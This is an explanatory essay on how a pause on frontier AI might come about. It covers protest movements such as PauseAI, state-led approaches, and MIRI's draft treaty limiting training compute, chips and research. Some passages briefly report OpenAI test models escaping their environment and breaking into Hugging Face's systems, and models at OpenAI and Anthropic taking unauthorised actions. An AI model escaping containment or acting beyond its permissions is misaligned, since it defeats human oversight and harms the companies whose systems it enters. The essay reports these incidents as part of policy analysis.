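# How a pause on frontier AI might come about: theories of change and objections

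## What a pause on frontier AI means and why no company stops alone

A pause on frontier AI would stop companies from building models more capable than the best existing ones, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. An open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. Since then, protest groups, researchers, public figures and some heads of AI companies have called for a pause or for something milder. They disagree about how it could come about, and each camp has its own theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an action leads to a goal. A protest group, for instance, has to explain how a crowd outside an office in London would change what engineers do in a data centre in Texas.

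Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology improves. This makes rules harder to draft, because a company has to know in advance whether a rule will cover its next model.

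Proposals for a pause usually set the limit in terms of compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres and electricity that support them. The compute used to train a model roughly indicates how powerful it will be, and governments can monitor chips or refuse to export them because they are physical objects. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company divides its compute between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research, so giving more to safety leaves less for the other two.

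Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. A large part of AI research is software engineering, so a model that writes software well speeds up the work that produces its successor. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the acceleration had begun that summer because AI was speeding up AI research.

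Advocates of a pause share the premise that AI capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Many people reject this premise, including some participants in a 2023 debate on pausing who expected AI systems to turn out safe by default. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* is about that debate.

### Four demands

David Manheim, who also took part in that debate and favoured a pause, thought afterwards that many opponents were arguing against something supporters did not want. The words "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" cover at least four demands, which differ in who must act and what would end the restriction.

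The simplest kind of pause lasts for a fixed term. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for one in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. They were to do this publicly and in a way that outsiders could check, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. A fixed-term pause ends on schedule, whatever anyone has learnt by then. The Institute acknowledged this difficulty in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which accepted that the governance measures it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

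A pause until conditions are met has no set length, and somebody must judge whether they have been met. PauseAI, an international protest group, calls in its *Theory of Change* for a worldwide halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The group expects no country to stop by itself, so governments would have to act together. One version from the 2023 debate would last only until governments had set up a regulator for frontier models, similar to the US agency that approves medicines. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a hybrid, in which states agree on a fixed period and found a new organisation at its start. When the period ends, that organisation specifies the conditions under which development can safely continue.

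Unlike a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, would have no end point. Governments would have to impose it everywhere and maintain it indefinitely. Its terms are narrower than those of a pause, since companies could keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence. Demands for a permanent ban are also rarer than the headlines suggest. The best-known text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in, so it is formally a conditional demand.

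Not all of its signatories read it that way. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. But Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The same press release quotes the actor Stephen Fry as saying that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was controllable, so the prohibition would in effect be permanent.

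Such a ban may not stay narrow in practice either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. A government that followed this advice would have to restrict frontier models well before anyone called them superintelligent.

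Pacing, the mildest of the four, limits how fast frontier AI improves without stopping it. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The companies would act first, though Amodei wants governments to require the same of all of them. Pacing as a whole has no end date or condition for ending, and each delay lasts as long as the safety work and the checking take.

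### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 incident

The March 2023 letter drew 31,810 signatures, by the Institute's count. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among the signatories. A year later, writing for the Institute in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) reported that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had signed an executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre did not show that the letter caused any of these measures, and he thought the most powerful systems remained largely ungoverned.

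Even people who had signed the letter were lukewarm about a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend the letter's request. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, and the letter was a compromise that people signed to support something else. In 2026, Amodei objected that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

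The superintelligence statement followed on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on a kind of AI that did not yet exist and set no date, unlike the letter, which had named a model and a number of months. It also dropped the letter's appeal to laboratories and did not specify who should impose the prohibition, though only governments could. About 65,000 people signed in the first month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates and, from opposite sides of US politics, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

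On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). People on several sides of the argument now cite the breach. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports about it on 26 August, which Forlini summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

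Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable system with the same disposition could cause catastrophic damage. The incident is one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, along with recursive self-improvement. He admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Two months before his essay, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need.

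### Why nobody wants to stop first

Companies do sometimes halt training on their own. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Both were also reportedly working on new, more powerful models. Halting some training to deal with one's own failure is a limited step. A full unilateral pause, in which one company or country gives up frontier development while its rivals continue, is much harder to bring about.

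*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but not that of its rivals. If one company stops, its rivals keep training, and it may lose years of work and its place at the frontier. Another company still builds the dangerous model that the first one declined to build. That company is probably less careful, since the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to stop. The company that stopped bears all the losses, and the world is hardly any safer. Its rivals can all reason this way, so every one of them may carry on even if all their leaders would prefer a general halt. The Future of Life Institute suspected as much in 2023, when it wrote that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue.

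Investors also push against stopping, because they have put money into data centres and companies in the expectation of fast progress and cannot get back what the companies have already spent. *Who Can Say No?* attributes this pressure to how companies, capital and countries are arranged, and explicitly not to greed.

Governments have the same fear, with larger stakes. A government that leads in AI expects economic and strategic power from it, so even politicians who understand the risk may not want to slow their own industry. American critics of a moratorium point to China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes one who warns that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", though the paper models the race as a game and finds conditions under which a state gains by stopping. In a post on 6 December 2026, covered in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only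 pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei also opposed any American pause that was not part of a global one that included China.

However, a company or country that is well ahead can stop for as long as its lead lasts and still finish first. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a surgical pause. For example, if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, had made similar promises, which Astral Codex Ten found believable to varying degrees. To time such a pause, a company has to know how long its lead is and how close the danger is, and it may not know either.

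The fear also depends on what each party believes about the others. If they could all see that their rivals had stopped, much of the reason to keep going would disappear. This is why nearly every serious proposal mentions verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Rivals have managed this before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

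### Three routes to a pause

If no company will stop first, a pause requires all the main developers to stop at about the same time. Advocates have three accounts of how that could happen, each starting with a different group of people.

In PauseAI's version of the voters' route, volunteers protest, write to politicians and explain the risks to anyone who will listen. As more of the public learns about the danger and wants something done, politicians notice and in time feel responsible themselves. A small group of governments then opens negotiations on a treaty, perhaps at a summit, and other countries join until the halt is international. PauseAI is encouraged by the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also sees a shortcut in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train AI, TSMC manufactures them,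 and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If campaigners or governments got any one of those three companies to stop, the group argues, the whole industry would have to pause.

On the states' route, the decisive step is that the US and Chinese governments both come to fear superintelligence more than losing the race to build it. They agree to halt work towards it, and the other states that could host frontier development sign as well. They then restrict both compute and research into better algorithms, because if they limited only one, capabilities would keep improving through the other. Verification reassures each side that the other hasn't carried on in secret. The halt gives researchers time for careful work on safety, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says even five years might not be enough.

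In Amodei's plan, each frontier company first admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already committed to this. The evaluators can see whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, which lets rivals believe it. Companies in democratic countries can then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, the democratic governments try to bring in the authoritarian ones. As written, the plan leads to slower progress rather than a stop. Amodei would support a full pause if it were global, but he put the chance of China joining one at "very low", and added, "but we should try".

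## The case for a mass movement: voters first, then governments

PauseAI believes that experts are already worried about AI and that most of the public already wants it slowed down, so it does not see winning the argument as the main task. It cites a figure of 86% of AI researchers who consider the problem of controlling AI real and important. PauseAI blames the absence of a pause on commercial incentives and on people's failure to grasp the speed of progress and the scale of the danger. It argues that the best model sells for far more than its rivals, which gives people inside the laboratories strong reasons to work on capabilities even if they understand the risk. It also says that nearly everyone, including experts, underestimates how fast AI is improving, and that people find it hard to take in how bad the outcome could be.

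The group wants a treaty because the race keeps any company or country from stopping alone. Its protests also help it recruit, and its volunteers expect the press to come even for a small crowd because the subject is new. The volunteers also act as amateur lobbyists, staying in touch with politicians and pressing them to put AI risk on the agenda. They lobby because the group believes "a lack of information and a lack of emotional internalization" holds politicians back.

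### Why a convinced politician does nothing

By mid-2026, two of PauseAI's organisers, Da Rui and Fournes, had a different diagnosis. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they imagine a policy expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and would put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. Her constituents write to her about other things. More information would not change this, because what she lacks is voters who care about the issue, whom she can see and count, and who will remember it at the next election.

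In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with the group but said she could not act without public support. This is one conversation, reported by people who were raising money to build that support. Bricmont may also have been politely declining to help.

In a comment under the essay, a volunteer from PauseAI Australia recalled a first meeting with a politician's staff, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, since surveys showed that about four-fifths of people worried about the technology's downsides, but later concluded that most worried people do not write to anyone.

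Fear for their reputations also discourages politicians from speaking. Fournes, now PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance, where a fund manager who loses money can blame the market and keep his clients if everybody else lost money too, but not if he lost alone. A politician who warns early about human extinction risks being wrong alone, and a large, respectable movement would make it safer to speak.

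To explain what makes politicians notice a movement, da Rui and Fournes cite four qualities listed by Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They do not mind if supporters' letters are clumsy, because expert briefers make the argument and the letters show that voters took time to find out whom to write to and what to say. The group's own tool, Activoice, fits awkwardly with this reasoning, since it lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. An office that recognises such emails can count them, but it learns little from them about the senders' commitment.

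### From a constituency to a treaty

Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs five things:

- a public mandate strong enough that leaders gain by signing;
- broad agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

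Advocates of a mass movement expect experts and policy organisations to supply the elite agreement and the framework, and the movement to supply the rest. In their account, sympathetic politicians find it easier to act as voters organise, and some governments start to treat AI risk as a matter of national security. Each country that adopts rules makes it harder for others to hold out. Eventually a government with enough standing convenes international talks, as Britain did for the first AI Safety Summit.

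They think this will almost certainly take an event that breaks the inertia, rather than happen gradually. They use "the moment of the whirlwind", a phrase from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, for the surge of mass participation that can follow. The surge creates a brief opportunity that only an existing movement can use. This is their main reason for building an organisation now, before most voters care.

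The plan is weakest on the major powers. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote, though they hoped to build one, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores them. The essay's case for China rests mostly on Chinese scientists and officials who already take the risk seriously, which is closer to a strategy of persuading states than one of persuading voters. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but they answer that the incentives to carry on are much stronger with AI.

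The movement is meant to grow through organisers who train other organisers. The essay draws on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their prior organising experience and their ties to other participants. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser's account, also suggests that personal ties matter. Volunteers had handed out flyers, but virtually everyone who came knew somebody else who was going.

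### Elmore's case for outside pressure

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, argued for public campaigning. Most people in AI safety at the time did technical research, advised governments or worked at AI companies. She called this the inside game and thought the field was neglecting the outside game, pressure from people who do not depend on the institutions they want to change.

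Elmore's model was animal welfare, where she had worked. The Humane League campaigns for welfare pledges from meat companies, and it also protests. More radical activists might break into a farm at night, rescue some animals and film the conditions. This pressure gives companies a reason to make a pledge. Elmore expected something similar in AI. An outside evaluator who needs a laboratory's permission to test its models has to worry about losing access, but a laboratory under enough public pressure might beg to be evaluated.

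She also saw drawbacks in relying on insiders. Most people don't expect someone who considers a technology deadly to help build it, so safety researchers who work at AI companies can make the danger look smaller than it is. These researchers may also move closer to their employers' views over time.

Elmore liked "pause" as a slogan because it was short and, she thought, hard to misinterpret in a harmful way. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. A call to pause also requires companies to show that their systems are safe, whereas by default critics have to show that they are dangerous. Elmore was content to leave the legal details to legislators, since a campaign only has to communicate what the law should achieve. But the word proved easier to misread than she had hoped, as David Manheim found in the 2023 debate.

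Da Rui and Fournes also want a single demand, for much the same reason: nobody can rally a crowd behind a hedged list of policies. They are less committed to it, though, and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

Elmore worried most that the cause would become partisan. She wrote that if Donald Trump took up the slogan, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She could suggest little beyond a broad coalition to make the movement harder to pigeonhole.

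Outsiders and insiders do not always help each other. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's essay, one critic accused Elmore of unwarranted personal attacks on people in AI safety and said these made it hard to work with PauseAI. A PauseAI US employee agreed with Elmore, replying that she confronts people who join AI companies with the idea that doing so is morally wrong. Other commenters thought somebody should do this. The dispute matters because Elmore's model needs insiders who can use the pressure that outsiders create.

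### How large the movement is

PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, or roughly $200,000 a year, with groups in more than 15 countries. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The French chapter, the first to support itself, had more than a hundred paying members, and the German one had briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. In the groups' first joint campaign, timed for an AI summit in India, twelve chapters got supporters to send thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

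Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British chapter, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes called it the largest AI safety protest to date.

Something like the event they had been waiting for came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, amid coverage of the warnings and of AI agents hacking companies.

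Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The figure comes from a brief item on a small news site, so it may be rough. If it is right, the crowd was more than three times the size of February's, but still no more than about one-twentieth of the number who had signed up in September. Signing up on a website also shows far less commitment than Tilly had in mind.

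The most widespread action was a national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026, held under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". It was organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions had launched that August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow.

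Reliable figures for national turnout are hard to find, and the local counts were low. KQED put the crowd outside OpenAI's San Francisco office at about two dozen, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If those two sites were typical, 50 sites would have drawn between 1,000 and 3,000 people, though a few large rallies elsewhere could have raised the total a good deal. Irreplaceable itself invited a comparison with June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. If the turnout estimate is roughly right, the walkout was hundreds of times smaller than that rally.

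### Jobs, children and data centres

The quickest way for the movement to grow is to ally with people who already have grievances against AI. In March 2026 PauseAI was among the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Other signatories included the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and a parents' group. PauseAI counts its supporters in the thousands, while AFL-CIO unions represent millions of workers.

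Campaigners disagree about whether such allies strengthen the demand for a pause or replace it with their own demands. Da Rui and Fournes cite the February march as evidence that allies strengthen it. PauseAI organised the march with groups concerned about AI's present harms, including a new one called Pull the Plug. They report that at a citizens' assembly at the end of the day, people who had come because of those harms arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord". They also describe a campaign named "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with unemployment and then introduces people to the risk of catastrophe.

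A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay, was more worried. He estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints, and he thought the group could become a general anti-AI organisation. When somebody raises data centres, his chapter sticks to the facts and steers the conversation back to extinction. A safety researcher replied that this was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain.

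Later events in London give the doubters some support. Pull the Plug held its own march on 5 December 2026, and *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) put the turnout in the hundreds. The invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and called for regulation and more democratic oversight, but not for a pause. The people at the February assembly may well have changed their minds, but ten months later the organisation that had marched beside PauseAI was still making its own demand. People who stay for a discussion after a march are probably also easier to persuade than most.

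In the United States the coalition adopted the demand but attached many other concerns to it. Irreplaceable's supporters refused to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". PauseAI was not among the 22 partners. Stop the AI Race, a partner whose concerns were closer to PauseAI's, had one of its organisers speak at the San Francisco rally.

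Some allies might settle for less than a pause. A union might accept job guarantees, parents might accept age limits on chatbots, and a town might accept having a data centre built somewhere else. Any of these deals would let companies go on training stronger models, and a politician looking for the easiest way to satisfy a mixed group would start with them. The alliance is more likely to hold together if its members come to see the race between companies as the common cause of their troubles, which PauseAI hopes to teach them.

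PauseAI has tried to protect itself from drift. Its chapters share a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name, but these rules don't bind its allies. Da Rui and Fournes also promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment", which is hard to reconcile with organising a march alongside Pull the Plug. Their best reply is that public concern is rising whatever they do, and that without an organised movement people may express it in angrier ways and make caring about AI safety look disreputable.

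### Hunger strikes and blockades

Some campaigners think companies and governments can ignore a march too easily. Members of Stop AI, an American protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to pledge to stop releasing frontier models if the other big companies agreed to do the same. A company could make that promise without falling behind, since it would take effect only once the others had agreed.

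A hunger strike needs only one person, and it shows more commitment than any petition can. Radicals may also help moderates. Elmore observed that the existence of radical vegans seemed to make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a hearing from institutions. Da Rui and Fournes accept a version of this. They use the social movement strategist Bill Moyer's scheme, in which a lasting movement needs a "rebel" who forces the issue onto the public agenda, as well as reformers inside institutions, organisers and concerned citizens.

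They do not want PauseAI to be the rebel. Its protests are supposed to show how many serious, ordinary people want a pause, and a reputation for defiance would damage its credibility and put such people off. Above all, they fear association with violence, which they think could destroy the movement's legitimacy if the movement did not respond quickly. PauseAI's policy is to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and refuse to ally with them. The essay's warning covers "violent or illegal factions", so a peaceful but illegal blockade would also count as a danger.

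The constituency argument is another reason to doubt disruptive protest. If politicians hold back because too few voters care, a dozen arrests will not directly change that. Disruption could help indirectly, by getting the issue into the news and attracting people who would never block a door themselves, but PauseAI would then need enough organisers to get them involved.

### Money and organisers

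Da Rui and Fournes consider that capacity the weakest link. Newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could take them in, and they wrote that it was clearly short of funding, not willing people. They needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to carry out their plan, including new chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, they could also run paid campaigns and hire senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU.

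They were appealing for donations, so they unsurprisingly named money. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He gave no probability that such a movement would then win a pause. When they published the appeal, their funds were due to run out in October 2026. The rush of new supporters came in September.

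## The case for an international halt agreed between states

Da Rui and Fournes describe a politician who accepts the danger but does nothing because her voters have never asked her to act. Other advocates of a halt think most politicians are silent because nobody has sat down with them and explained the risk. These advocates think only governments can end the race, since only governments can bind every company at once and make agreements with one another. They therefore approach ministers, civil servants and lawmakers first and treat public pressure as an aid.

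The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and the AI Futures Project all hold some version of this view, though they use different methods and disagree about how strict a deal to ask for.

### Persuading officials

MIRI used to prioritize technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It later put policy and communications first, and in 2024 it said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Members of both houses of the US Congress have asked MIRI which laws would help. It replied in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that it had more to say about proposals that would deal with the core of the problem than about easier bills that might serve as stepping stones. MIRI also wrote in 2024 that it expected public opinion would have to shift further before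 the world changed course.

*The Direct Institutional Plan*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and asking each of them to take a position. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research, as well as a licensing system for advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running an AI, that it will not use a forbidden capability. ControlAI wants individual countries to pass such laws first and then press for a treaty.

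In a pilot campaign in Britain, ControlAI won public support from more than 20 parliamentarians of several parties in under three months. That was more than a third of those it briefed, which is some evidence that information alone can persuade politicians. But the figure covers only those who agreed to a meeting, and endorsing a campaign is far easier for a politician than voting to close down part of an industry. ControlAI later reported that, with one staff member in each country, it had raised the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. In the United States, it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives, an approach similar to PauseAI's letter-writing.

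The AI Futures Project tries to persuade with detailed stories about the future. Its first, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that millions of people had read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. In July 2026 the project published a second scenario, about what governments should do instead. The host of a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it would unfold. Writing out the details can expose a gap in a plan, but vivid detail can also make an unlikely chain of events feel likely to readers.

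### Limits on training, chips and research

MIRI's proposed treaty for governments is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. Each of its fifteen articles has notes on the reasons for it and the older treaties it borrows from. Scher and his colleagues call the treaty's numbers best guesses.

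They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

These limits are low. GPT-4, the ceiling proposed in the 2023 open letter, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the agreement would rule out a run a tenth of that size. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and his colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect that better methods will get more out of each FLOP by the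 time an agreement comes into force.

People could go on using existing models. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download and cannot get them back, so the draft separately limits further training of them. For a training run in the middle band, a developer would hand over its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could halt the run if the model began to look dangerous. The agency could also exempt applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold.

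The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. The cut-off is set at this level because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, whereas 100,000 would need less than three hours.

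Members would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and would destroy old ones only under supervision. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. The two leading governments could cap the number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a data centre were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

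Limits on chips alone would not work for long. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without telling the inspectors. A single invention can also bring years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

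The draft therefore restricts research into four things: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them. The agency would classify each line of work as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

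Scher and his colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. A similar rule for AI would affect far more ordinary academic work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, where much of the work is on the kind of general training methods the draft would control.

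### Outsiders and sanctions

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first it would consist of only the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. Scher and his colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and they start with these two countries because no deal would achieve much without them. The agency's head could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

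Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet unless members decided to stop that too. A country that joined could keep its chips and go on using AI, which Scher and his colleagues see as the main reward for signing. Taiwan is an awkward case because it manufactures most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and his colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in.

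If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members of the agreement would start with trade restrictions, limits on its assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members would agree in advance not to treat an attack that met these conditions as aggression.

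Scher and his colleagues spell this out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. But a country that never signed is free to treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war, and some possible holdouts have nuclear weapons. Under the draft rules, the Council also can't act on a violation unless its two founders agree, so either could block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own sanctions and armed forces.

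A member could leave with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and his colleagues concede that such barriers to leaving are hard to make effective, and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured sanctions to get nuclear weapons.

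### From a joint declaration to a halt

MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. Scher and his colleagues describe six stages as an illustration of how talks might go.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Each government starts tracking the chips on its own territory, and both fund research into ways of verifying compliance with a future agreement.

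In the second stage, the two governments open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and give notice before large training runs. They negotiate actual limits and test ways of monitoring them only in the third stage. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for research on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the last stage, the world builds superintelligence safely.

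MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the early steps as a way for the two countries to work up to a deal. These steps are easier to agree on, and arms control has often begun with hotlines and exchanges of data. But companies can keep building stronger models throughout the first two stages, and the path has no dates. In the full report that contains the draft agreement, Scher and his colleagues give strong reasons for not waiting. Chips spread to more places every year, governments may start to build secret data centres, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch how people use it as well as what they train.

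### How the agreement could fail

Scher and his colleagues thought in November 2025 that their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately. They were open about what could go wrong later.

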